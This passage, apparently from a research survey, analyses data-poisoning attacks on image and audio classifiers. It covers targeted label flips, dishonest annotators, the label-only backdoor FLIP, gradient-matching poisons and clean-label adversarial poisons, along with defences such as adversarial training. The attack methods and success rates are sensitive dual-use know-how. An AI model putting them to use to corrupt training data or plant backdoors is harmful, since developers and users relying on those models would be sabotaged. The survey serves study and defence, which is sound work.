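An attack that affects only class $s$ can therefore lower accuracy by at most $\beta_s$, even if the model stops recognising the class. The limit is 2.7 points for trucks and 10 points for one of ten equal classes. Dahme states that the limit holds for any model and any attack, but it doesn't cover damage that spills over to other classes. A developer who checks recall class by class would immediately see the drop for class $s$.

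The poisoning rate understates the attack. The training set held only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips mislabelled 26% of them. That is still well below the 50% threshold for a single wrong label, probably because the target class is so large. There are about 31 cars for every truck, so a truck that sounds somewhat like a car already has many recordings labelled "car" near it, and a few flips can be enough to get it classified as a car. Dahme tested no other target, such as bus, so this explanation remains a guess.

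The unchanged accuracy is also suspicious. According to Dahme, the clean model classified almost no trucks as cars. If it had recognised most trucks, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either the clean model already misclassified many trucks in other ways, such as calling them buses, or chance gains in other classes hid the loss. The test set was also small, and its reported percentages fit a total of about 39 trucks.

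Flipping more labels barely changed the success rate. It was 94.9% with 96 flips and again 95.7% with 192, which is roughly every truck in the training set. Dahme also stamped a small bright square on the spectrograms (images of the sound) of the relabelled trucks as a backdoor trigger. The model then misclassified 94.87% of test trucks whether or not they carried the square, so the trigger added nothing to the effect of the label flips.

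### Annotators who give their second choice

All the attacks so far give every relabelled example of a class the same wrong label. A dishonest annotator could instead choose a plausible wrong label for each image. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, simulate annotators as neural networks. An honest annotator labels each image with its network's most probable class, and a dishonest one uses the second most probable.

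This is close to the rule that picks the highest-scoring wrong class, except that the annotator doesn't know the true label. If their first guess is wrong, their second may be right, and the attempted sabotage then produces a correct label. Dawson and Polikar counted 1,168 such cases in one simulation with three dishonest annotators out of ten.

One study tested two attacks on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In the flooding attack, one dishonest annotator supplies far more labels than everyone else. On MNIST, nine honest annotators gave 1,000 labels each and the dishonest one gave up to 49,000, or 84% of the total. In the other attack, every annotator supplies the same number of labels, and the number of dishonest annotators grows. Three methods for training on noisy labels, including DivideMix, failed as the share of labels from dishonest annotators increased.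 A method that modelled each annotator separately stayed accurate under flooding. It also tolerated more dishonest annotators than the other methods did, but failed when there were too many.

In these experiments, large numbers of second-choice labels defeated some standard methods. Dawson and Polikar tried no other rule for the dishonest annotators, so it is unclear whether second choices do more harm than other wrong labels. At 84% wrong labels, a random or next-index rule might have been just as destructive.

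The simulated annotators also undermine one another because each uses a network trained on a different small sample (only 200 images for MNIST), so they can choose different wrong labels. For one handwritten 4, the three dishonest annotators chose 2, 9 and 1, which split the vote against the correct label. Annotators who shared a single network could avoid this, but their labels would be suspiciously similar.

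### A backdoor made only of labels

FLIP, the attack by Jha and colleagues, also sets each example's label separately, but it searches for labels that plant a backdoor. With these labels, clean images change a model's parameters in the same way as images with the trigger would.

At the start of the search, the candidate labels push the model in almost the same direction as correct labels would. After roughly 200 batches, the direction abruptly switches to match that of the triggered images. A batch of ordinary photographs with well-chosen wrong labels can therefore replace a batch with the trigger.

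In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model classify trucks as deer. The table shows how often this worked for three kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 network. The last column gives results for a simple comparison, also tested with the wave pattern, in which the attacker relabels random trucks as deer.

| Labels flipped | FLIP, faint wave pattern | FLIP, patches in the corners | FLIP, three altered pixels | Random trucks relabelled as deer |
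|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | |
| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | |
| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, the wave pattern worked 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The three-pixel trigger was much harder to implant.

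Random relabelling probably creates no backdoor. At 1,500 flips, clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Trucks make up a tenth of the test set, so a model that misclassified 23% of trucks without any trigger would lose the same amount. This calculation roughly holds at every level tested. Relabelling all 5,000 trucks gave a measured success rate of 94.9%, but clean accuracy was 83.0% because the model had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from. With 1,500 FLIP labels, clean accuracy fell by a similar 2.5 points, but the trigger worked on almost every truck.

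When labels were flipped at random, errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips. Relabelling 10% of trucks produced a 7.7% success rate, 30% produced 23.0% and 50% produced 42.9%. The majority argument predicts few errors until half of a class has the wrong label. The networks trained for 200 epochs, long enough to fit nearly all their training labels. A network that memorises mislabelled trucks may classify a new truck according to the training examples it resembles, so its errors reflect the proportion of wrong labels and not just the most common label.

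FLIP's advantage comes mostly from which images it relabels. The counts by Dey and Islam imply that at least 1,006 of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack relabelled trucks as deer, the same flip as in the random comparison. Jha and colleagues found that flipping the images with the highest scores in the search worked far better than flipping random or low-scoring ones. Picking the images whose pixels best matched the trigger gave 32.0% success at 1,500 flips, barely better than picking at random.

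In the dog-to-cat attack, at least 1,415 flips relabelled dogs as cats, so the method came much closer to relabelling a single class. This may be because FLIP can use the existing overlap between dogs and cats, whereas connecting trucks to deer relies partly on other classes. Two sets of labels are too few to confirm this.

The distance between classes made little difference to the final success rate. Dey and Islam ran FLIP with 1,500 flips on four pairs of classes and trained three models for each pair.

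| Source and target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| truck to deer | 99.7% |
| automobile to truck | 99.4% |
| dog to cat | 94.7% |
| cat to dog | 94.4% |

The truck-to-deer attack, which uses the most dissimilar pair, did best, even though clean models almost never mistake trucks for deer. But all four attacks are near the maximum at this number of flips, and using fewer might reveal larger differences between them. Dissimilarity may matter more for concealment, since audits that look for FLIP's labels removed the truck-to-deer attack much more completely than the other three.

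The attack's success also depends on the victim's network, dataset and training method. With the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, success was 82.4% on ResNet-18 and 69.5% on VGG-19, another image classifier. On the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, it was 57.0%. Labels designed for ResNet-32 worked 98.0% of the time on ResNet-18, better than labels designed for ResNet-18 itself. When the victim only trained a new last layer on a large pretrained model, success fell to 40%.

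The trigger also affects how well the attack works. Dey and Islam reached only 32.4% with a patch in one corner instead of all four. When Jha and colleagues tried to make the trigger work on images of every class, not just trucks, the attack was weaker but still effective.

In knowledge distillation, the attacker can label each image with a set of probabilities instead of a single class. A variant called softFLIP mixes each image's true label with the probabilities found by the search. For the same loss of clean accuracy, it achieved higher attack success than FLIP did with ordinary labels. Part of the clean accuracy that FLIP loses is therefore due to rounding each set of probabilities to a single class.

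### How much the wrong class changes a targeted attack

None of these experiments tests every wrong class on the same input and reports each result. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* is included here because it does, although its attacks alter images and leave the labels correct. The attacker picks one test image and a "poison class", the wrong class they want the model to give it. They then use a method called gradient matching to make faint changes to 1% of the training images, so that training on them pushes the model towards that class.

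The study used 100 CIFAR-10 test images from each class and all nine poison classes, with eight training runs for each combination, for a total of 72,000 attacks. It left out the 1,135 combinations of image and poison class for which the clean model already gave the wrong answer, so that these mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

The study also proposes two ways to predict how hard a poison class will be, using only a clean model. The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the size of the smallest single training step that makes the model give the desired answer. For a test image $x_t$, a poison class $y_p$ and clean parameters $\theta_c$,

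$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\ \theta_c-\eta\, g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_p;\theta_c),$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class. A class that the model already scores highly for that image usually needs only a small step. The distance thus reflects the same score gap that favours near labels in theory.

The budget measure $\tau$ estimates how much poisoned data the attacker needs at minimum. It uses the parameters $\theta_p$ reached by that single step. Training can settle at $\theta_p$ only if the gradients from the poisoned data cancel those from the clean data. In a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, the product of the parameters and one example's gradient can't fall below $-W\big(\tfrac{C-1}{e}\big)$, where $W$ is Lambert's function, the solution of $W(z)\,e^{W(z)}=z$. For ten classes this limit is about $-1.10$. The poisoned data, relative to the clean data, must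 therefore amount to at least

$$\tau=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\theta_p\cdot \bar g(\theta_p)}{W\big(\tfrac{C-1}{e}\big)}\right\},$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the clean training set. The study applies this bound to deep networks.

For each true class, the next table compares the hardest poison class to induce with the easiest. A measure ranks the two correctly if its value is larger for the harder one.

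| True class | Success, hardest poison class | Success, easiest poison class | $\delta$ ranks them correctly? | $\tau$ ranks them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 57% | 74% | Yes | Yes |
| automobile | 83% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| bird | 60% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| cat | 92% | 99% | No | Yes |
| deer | 86% | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| dog | 91% | 98% | Yes | No |
| frog | 83% | 98% | Yes | Yes |
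| horse | 69% | 87% | No | No |
| ship | 67% | 93% | Yes | Yes |
| truck | 80% | 95% | Yes | Yes |

The choice of poison class changed success by 15 points on average and by 26 points for ships. These gaps are between the highest and lowest of nine averages, which exaggerates the differences a little, so the 7-point gaps for automobiles, cats and dogs may mean less than the others. Success is also close to 100% for several classes, so a better choice could raise it only slightly.

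Each measure ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly. The study attributes the mistakes for cats and dogs to their small gaps in success, but that doesn't explain horses, where the gap is 18 points and both measures are wrong. The ranges around the averages also overlap heavily. For airplanes, $\delta$ was $0.119\pm0.042$ for the hardest poison class and $0.105\pm0.030$ for the easiest, so $\delta$ is a weak guide for any single image. The average values of $\tau$ correspond to about 20 to 170 poisoned images, well below the 500 that the attacks used, so $\tau$ is a loose minimum.

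The choice of image affected attack success more than the choice of poison class, at least for airplanes. The study ranked test images by how often clean models classified them correctly across all epochs of 100 training runs. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the highest-ranked airplanes and 93.83% of the time on the lowest-ranked. That gap is 47 points, compared with 17 points between the easiest and hardest poison classes. However, these airplanes came from the extremes of the ranking, and across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between ranking and attack success was only $-0.144$.

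A clean model's final confidence poorly predicted whether the attack would succeed. In one test with airplanes and the poison class bird, the model gave two groups of images more than 99.8% probability of being airplanes, yet the attack succeeded on 46.8% of one group and 90.5% of the other. The groups differed in how consistently models had classified them during training. An attacker who picks targets using only one reference model's final probabilities would miss this difference.

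Whether the ranking of images works also depends on the dataset. It failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the poisoning rate was much lower (0.05%). In one test, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of the most reliably learned images and 25.0% of the least reliably learned ones, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. The study attributes this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and predictions during training are erratic.

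## Altering images towards a chosen wrong class

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker might add faint patterns typical of cats to a photograph labelled "dog". A model trained on many such images can learn to connect cat patterns with the label "dog", and may then classify ordinary cats as dogs. In these attacks, the target class is the wrong class that the altered image imitates. The attacker still has to choose it, and can use the same rules as for label flips.

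### Altered images with new labels

The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such small changes work because images contain useful patterns that people don't notice. Take two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, and let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a pattern appears in image $x$. The pattern is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is also robust if it stays useful after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

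$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

The shape of an animal's ears is probably robust, whereas a faint texture may be useful but not robust.

To test whether non-robust patterns are enough for classification, they used a trained network to alter every training image towards a target class $t$:

$$x'=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),t\big).$$

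They then gave the altered image the label $t$, so a person would see an ordinary image with the wrong label. One version of the dataset used random targets and another used the next-index rule. The table shows how well new networks trained on each version classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
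|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled, next-index targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In both altered datasets, the non-robust patterns match the new label, but the datasets differ in how well the visible content predicts that label. Under the random rule, a picture of a dog is equally likely to have any of the ten labels, because the draw includes the true class, so the visible dog is almost no help in predicting the label. Under the next-index rule, every dog has the label "frog", so a network can also fit the training set by learning that dogs are frogs, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network partly did this, giving 16.2% of test images the next class in the list.

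Random targets have another advantage. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten robust patterns. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but only 6.81% with next-index targets, compared with 10% for guessing. A small alteration can't reverse a robust pattern, but it can shift one slightly towards the target. With random targets, the visible content doesn't oppose this weak signal. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.

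Differences in training may also have contributed to the gap between the two rules. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used different learning rates for the two datasets and applied data augmentation (random changes to the images during training) only with random targets. On Restricted ImageNet, only the learning rate differed, and the gap was still 23.5 points.

The results also depend on how the attacker makes the alterations. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the next-index experiment with larger alterations. In one version, the new network assigned 23.7% of test images to their true class and 40.4% to the next class. Nakkiran then designed alterations that fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. A network trained on those images assigned 2.5% of test images to their true class and 75.9% to the next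 class. Fooling one network is therefore not enough, because the alteration has to contain patterns that other networks also learn.

### The same images with correct labels

Nakkiran also pointed out that the next-index experiment implies a poisoning attack with correct labels. Suppose an attacker takes the altered images and moves every label back by one, so that each image has its true label again. A network trained on them would then predict one class earlier than before. The 43.7% of test images that were classified correctly would now get the previous class, with cats labeled as birds and dogs as deer. The 16.2% that used to get the next class would now be correct, so the attack would reduce accuracy from 95.3% to about 16%.

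Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of attack directly in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They altered every training image using a crafting network trained on clean data, and kept the correct labels. An untargeted version increased the crafting network's loss on the true class without choosing which wrong class the image moved towards. A class-targeted version moved images of each class $i$ towards class $i+3$, a consistent class map. The victim then trained a network from scratch. The table gives that network's accuracy on clean images under two limits on the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

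| Dataset and limit | No attack | Untargeted | Class $i$ towards class $i+3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet, 4 | 66.56% | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| ImageNet, 8 | 66.56% | 36.63% | 1.45% |

Random noise within the larger limit left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage depends on what the alterations contain. At the smaller limit, the fixed map did more harm than the untargeted attack on all five network types tested on CIFAR-10. At the larger limit, both attacks pushed accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, leaving little room for a difference between them.

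The contrast was far greater on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack moved images from its 1,000 classes towards a few others, so the added patterns were only weakly related to an image's label and the victim model did not use them. Untargeted results also varied with the random starting point of each alteration, and the figures in the table come from one of the better attempts. The average advantage of the fixed map may therefore be larger than the table shows.

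The victim model's mistakes were in the opposite direction to the alterations. If the attacker had made dogs resemble cats, the model classified clean images of cats as dogs. It also fitted the altered training images almost perfectly but failed on the originals of those images.

Relabelling the altered images removed most of the damage. When Fowl and colleagues gave each image from the untargeted attack the class that the crafting network predicted for it after the alteration, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the paper, therefore calls the relabelled images ineffective poisons, although accuracy was still about 16 points below that of clean training. The improvement came mostly from patterns in the images. When the same crafting network labelled photographs of house numbers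 with CIFAR-10 classes, training on them gave only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A victim can't easily use relabelling as a defence, because it requires the crafting network, which has to be trained on clean data.

Relabelled images can teach a network to recognise a class that is missing from the dataset. In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues removed every cat photograph from a relabelled dataset, but kept images of another class that they had altered to resemble cats. The trained network recognised ordinary cats, but it failed on ordinary frogs because the removed cat photographs had been the ones labelled "frog".

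### Five target rules against adversarial training

The main defence against these attacks is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then trains on the changed image. This discourages the model from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a model trained on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted CIFAR-10 data to 83.01%.

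Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, give a theoretical reason why it helps. Adversarial training on altered images minimises an upper bound on the loss on the original ones. If the attacker's change $\delta$ is no larger than the changes $\delta'$ that the developer searches over, then undoing the attack is one of those changes, and

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\le\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+\delta'),y\big).$$

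Wang and colleagues looked for alterations that would still work against adversarial training, and compared five rules for choosing the target class. They altered every CIFAR-10 training image and kept the labels correct. They used an adversarially trained network to craft the alterations, because those from an ordinary network had almost no effect on adversarially trained models. They measured robust accuracy, which is accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered to fool the trained model.

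| Rule for the target class | Same target throughout a class? | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Ineffective |
| Least likely class | Not necessarily | Ineffective |
| Most confusing class | Not necessarily | Ineffective |
| Next-index | Yes | Falls to about 30–35% |
| Swaps within fixed pairs | Yes | Falls to about 30–35% |

Without poisoning, robust accuracy was about 50%. Only the two consistent class maps reduced it substantially. Wang and colleagues concluded that the attack needs a consistent bias, in which each class has a single target that no other class shares.

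They then built a stronger attack, ADVIN, using the next-index rule. ADVIN alternates between altering the images and adversarially training a new network to assign them their target classes, instead of using a finished crafting network. It stops once the network assigns 99% of the images to their target classes. A victim that trained adversarially on the altered images had 0.57% robust accuracy, compared with 51.71% after clean training. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 56.52%, compared with 85.14% after clean training.

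The theoretical bound does not apply to these attacks because their changes to the images are too large. Wang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 32, whereas their victims trained against changes of at most 8. When a victim trained against changes of up to 32, ADVIN lowered its robust accuracy only from 29.38% to 27.83%. However, this defence also reduces accuracy on ordinary images, which was only 34.50% even with clean training data.

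### Similar and dissimilar swaps

"NearSwap" pairs classes by their class numbers, so its success is not evidence that target classes should be close in feature distance. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of similarity directly in their appendix. They used a confusion matrix to judge which classes were similar, then ran ADVIN with swaps between similar classes and between dissimilar ones. The table gives accuracy after adversarial training.

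| Target rule for ADVIN | Ordinary test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 85.14% | 51.71% |
| Next-index | 56.52% | 0.57% |
| Swaps by class number | 54.92% | 2.96% |
| Swaps between similar classes | 63.69% | 7.92% |
| Swaps between dissimilar classes | 55.91% | 5.95% |

Swaps between dissimilar classes did more harm than those between similar ones, by 7.8 points on ordinary images and 2.0 on attacked images. This is the opposite of the federated label-flipping result, where the nearest class worked best. But all four maps were highly damaging, and the differences between them were small compared with the effect of the attack.

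Other details of the attack mattered about as much as similarity. When Wang and colleagues stopped the next-index version after 90% of the images had reached their targets, instead of 99%, accuracy was 64.21% on ordinary images and 8.44% on attacked ones. They don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so a two-point difference in accuracy on attacked images may be chance.

### Why a consistent target helps

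The attacks with correct labels and the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues use similar alterations, but the target rule has a different role in each. The table compares what a network can learn from an altered image in each case.

| Label on the altered image | Target rule | Added patterns | Visible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Random | Match the label | Says almost nothing about the label |
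| Target class | Consistent class map | Match the label | Linked to a wrong label |
| True class | Random | Say almost nothing about the label | Matches the label |
| True class | Consistent class map | Linked to a wrong label | Matches the label |

Suppose an attacker adds cat patterns to images but keeps the correct labels. Under random targets, cat patterns appear about equally often with all ten labels, so they don't help the network predict the label. Under the next-index rule, they appear on every bird and on no other altered class. A network can then lower its training loss by treating cat patterns as evidence for "bird", which later causes it to misclassify real cats.

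Choosing the most confusing target can fail for a similar reason. If that target is "dog" for many cats, deer and horses, the dog patterns appear with three different labels. Each class therefore needs a single target, and the targets need to differ between classes. Wang and colleagues didn't test these two requirements separately, for example by giving several classes the same fixed target.

The least-likely rule may have another weakness, because it requires moving an image all the way to the class that suits it least. The comparison of the five rules doesn't show how often the alterations reached their targets, so incomplete alterations could explain some of the failures.

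The victim models' mistakes support this explanation less clearly in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in Fowl and colleagues'. The next-index rule adds airplane patterns to trucks, so airplanes should be mistaken for trucks. Instead, Wang and colleagues report that attacked images of trucks tended to be classified as airplanes. The share of attacked ships classified as airplanes also rose from 12% to 53% under the next-index rule and to 54% under the pair swaps, although neither rule links those two classes. These mistakes are harder to interpret because the attack on the test images also affects them. Still, the adversarially trained models don't seem to have simply learned a reversed mapping between classes.

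### Later attacks and pretrained victims

The comparison of five rules appears to have no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, but later attacks show that a fixed wrong class isn't always necessary. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes EntF, an attack that makes the features of different classes overlap. Its "pull" version moves each image towards the mean of the nearest class, while its "push" version only moves images away from their own class mean, without choosing a target. The survey presents EntF as a challenge to the view that adversarial training is safe when it covers changes as large as the attacker's. The theoretical bound doesn't rule out such an attack, because it limits the loss on clean images only if adversarial training can itself reach a low loss, and overlapping classes could prevent that.

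These attacks tend to work less well on pretrained networks, which many developers start from. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by six earlier methods. With five of the methods, the network still classified between 54% and 83% of clean test images correctly, compared with 84.10% after training on unaltered images. It already had useful features, so it relied less on the added patterns. The alterations became more effective when Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones.

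Their own attack, BAIT, lowered accuracy to 14.40%. It learns a perturbation $\delta^j$ for each class $j$ that should make a network predict $j$ even on an image $x^i$ of another class:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,i\big).$$

Li and colleagues make the task harder as the attack proceeds by changing $j$ from the highest-scoring wrong class to random classes, and then to the lowest-scoring class.

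Each perturbation still belongs to a single label, so BAIT is compatible with the consistency explanation even though it appears to conflict with the case for a fixed map. The wrong class has a different purpose here, because the finished training images carry the perturbation for their own true class. The victim learns to predict the label from the perturbation, which is missing from ordinary images. The six earlier methods didn't include ADVIN or the class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues, so it remains open how well those two work on pretrained networks.

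### Why label flips may behave differently

Let $g(y)$ be the wrong class chosen for class $y$. Flipping labels teaches the model to classify images of $y$ as $g(y)$, while altering images towards $g(y)$ teaches it to classify images of $g(y)$ as $y$. The two attacks teach the same mistakes only when $g$ swaps classes in pairs.

Suppose the nearest-class rule pairs both cats and horses with "dog". An attacker who flips labels teaches the model that cats and horses are both dogs, which is consistent. An attacker who alters images adds dog patterns to images labelled "cat" and "horse", so the model gets conflicting evidence about which class dog patterns indicate. Nothing teaches the model to misclassify cats unless the attacker also makes another class resemble them. Using different targets for different classes may therefore matter much more for altered images than for flipped labels.

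Perturbation and label-flipping attacks also leave the victim with different amounts of clean data. Most of the perturbation experiments above altered every training image, and the perturbations lose most of their effect when some images stay clean. When Wang and colleagues left 20% of the images unaltered, the victim reached 80.57% accuracy on ordinary images and 37.92% on attacked ones. Training on that clean 20% alone gave 73.98% and 35.15%, so adding the poisoned images helped. Fowl and colleagues found much the same with standard training, where adding the altered images to 10% clean data raised accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%. Label-flipping attacks usually have to work when only a few per cent of the data is poisoned and most examples of each class may still be correct.

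Finally, an attacker can relabel an image as any class, however unlikely, but alterations to the image have to stay small and may not be enough to reach some target classes. The failure of the least-likely rule against adversarial training is therefore weak evidence about relabelling images with their least likely class.

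## What wrong labels do to learned features

Wrong labels can lower a network's accuracy by moving its decision boundaries or by changing its features, and the victim has to retrain much more of the network in the second case. A developer with a small set of trusted labels can replace a damaged last layer with little compute, but repairing the features means retraining most of the network. Researchers who measured the features directly have mostly used random wrong labels, so their results give a baseline for judging particular choices of wrong class.

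### Memorisation and the spread of test features

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied how label noise disturbs neural collapse, the state in which each class's features gather at one point. They measured the disturbance with the ratio

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),\qquad \Sigma_B=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top}.$$

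$\Sigma_W$ is the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the spread of the class means around the global mean, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when none exists. Suppose the features are single numbers and there are two classes, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose means are 10 apart. Then $\Sigma_W=1$, $\Sigma_B=25$ and NC1 is 0.02. If the standard deviation doubles, NC1 rises to 0.08, so the square root of NC1 grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

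Nguyen and colleagues computed this ratio on test images and called it dilation. They compared it with a measure of memorisation,

$$\mathrm{mem}=\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in K_c}\big\|h_{i,c}-\mu_c^{\text{test}}\big\|,$$

where $K_c$ is the set of training examples of true class $c$ whose labels they corrupted, and $\mu_c^{\text{test}}$ is the mean feature vector of the class's test images. The measure is small if a dog labelled "cat" still has features like those of other dogs, and large if the network has moved it away from them.

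The main experiments used two classes from each of four image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers). The networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units and a final feature layer of only two units. Nguyen and colleagues replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the labels, drawing each new label at random from both classes. About half of the new labels were therefore correct, so the true error rate ran from about 1.25% to 20%.

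With ordinary cross-entropy, the square root of NC1 grew roughly linearly with memorisation until memorisation became large. To memorise a dog labelled "cat", the network has to separate it from other dogs using incidental details of the photograph. New photographs of dogs share some of these details, so their features probably scatter too.

The straight line alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because adding noise raises both memorisation and spread. Comparing training losses gives stronger evidence. At the same noise level, label smoothing, a variant of cross-entropy, gave less memorisation and less spread than standard cross-entropy, and its results lay on the same line. Two other losses followed different lines, so the relationship depends on the loss.

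An appendix reports the same experiment with three, five and ten classes, where the pattern was similar but less regular. It also reports a test of another kind of noise, in which a random 2.5–20% of each of two classes was split off and labelled as new classes. Memorisation and spread again rose together. Neither test compared different existing classes as the wrong label.

### Why label smoothing helps

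Label smoothing replaces the usual target, 100% probability for the labelled class, with a slightly less certain one. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 95% for the labelled class and 5% for the other. Under the usual target, cross-entropy keeps falling as the labelled class's score rises further above the other's. Under the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.9$ and rises beyond that, so training doesn't keep pushing the two classes apart.

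Nguyen and colleagues connect this to mislabelled examples through a simplified model. Let $\eta$ be the noise level, $r$ the spread of correctly labelled examples around their class mean, and $u$ the features of examples that belong to class 1 but have label 2. The model assumes the linear link from the experiments:

$$\eta\,\|\mu_1-u\|\le\frac{K\,r}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|},$$

with a constant $K$. The network can move mislabelled examples away from their true class only by accepting more spread. Moving them all the way to $\mu_2$, at a distance $D=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|$, requires

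$$\frac{r}{D}\ge\frac{\eta D}{K}.$$

Label smoothing keeps $D$ smaller, so the mislabelled examples have less distance to move and the clusters spread less relative to the distance between them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, at the best balance between fitting the wrong labels and keeping the clusters tight, this relative spread is smaller with label smoothing than without it. The proof covers two classes and low noise. It also assumes the linear link, which measures memorisation in raw feature units, so the proof assumes that the smaller scale of the smoothed features helps.

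Accuracy in larger networks agrees with the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 with and without label smoothing on all ten classes of the four datasets, with 10%, 20% or 30% of labels corrupted. Average accuracy was higher with smoothing in all 24 comparisons. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 30% corruption, it was 55.3% with smoothing and 52.5% without. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between the three runs in each setting, but the same method would rarely come out ahead all 24 times by chance.

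### Information imbalance

A cluster can spread without losing the information that a classifier needs. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses information imbalance, a measure that depends only on which examples are neighbours, not on the size of the distances between them. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure.

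Take $N$ examples and two sets of features for them, $A$ and $B$. For each example $i$, rank all the others by distance, starting from 0 for the nearest. Then find the nearest neighbour of $i$ in $A$ and look up its rank in $B$. The information imbalance is the sum of these ranks, scaled so that unrelated features give a value of about 1:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N(N-2)}\sum_{i,j:\;r^A_{ij}=0} r^B_{ij}.$$

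A value of $\Delta(A\to B)$ near 0 means that nearest neighbours in $A$ are also nearest neighbours in $B$. The value usually differs from $\Delta(B\to A)$, and if $\Delta(A\to B)$ is smaller, $A$ is the more informative set of features.

For example, let $A$ describe five photographs by two numbers each, while $B$ keeps only the first number.

| Photograph | Features in $A$ | Feature in $B$ | Nearest in $A$ | Its rank in $B$ | Nearest in $B$ | Its rank in $A$ |
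|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | 0 | Q | 0 | Q | 0 |
| Q | (2, 0) | 2 | P | 1 | R | 1 |
| R | (3, 9) | 3 | S | 1 | Q | 2 |
| S | (5, 9) | 5 | R | 0 | R | 0 |
| T | (9, 9) | 9 | S | 0 | S | 0 |

The ranks add up to 2 from $A$ to $B$ and to 3 from $B$ to $A$. With $N=5$ the scaling factor is $2/15$, so

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\tfrac{4}{15}\approx0.27,\qquad \Delta(B\to A)=\tfrac{6}{15}=0.40.$$

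$A$ is more informative, as expected, because $B$ discards the number that separates Q from R.

*Do Machine-Learning Atomic Descriptors and Order Parameters Tell the Same Story?* (2022) applies another version of the formula to liquid water. This version counts ranks from 1 and uses the factor $2/N^2$. On the same five photographs, it gives 0.56 and 0.64, and it would give 0.40 even for identical features. The two versions agree for large samples, such as the 2,000 test images that Umar and colleagues used.

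### Hidden features and final scores in wide networks

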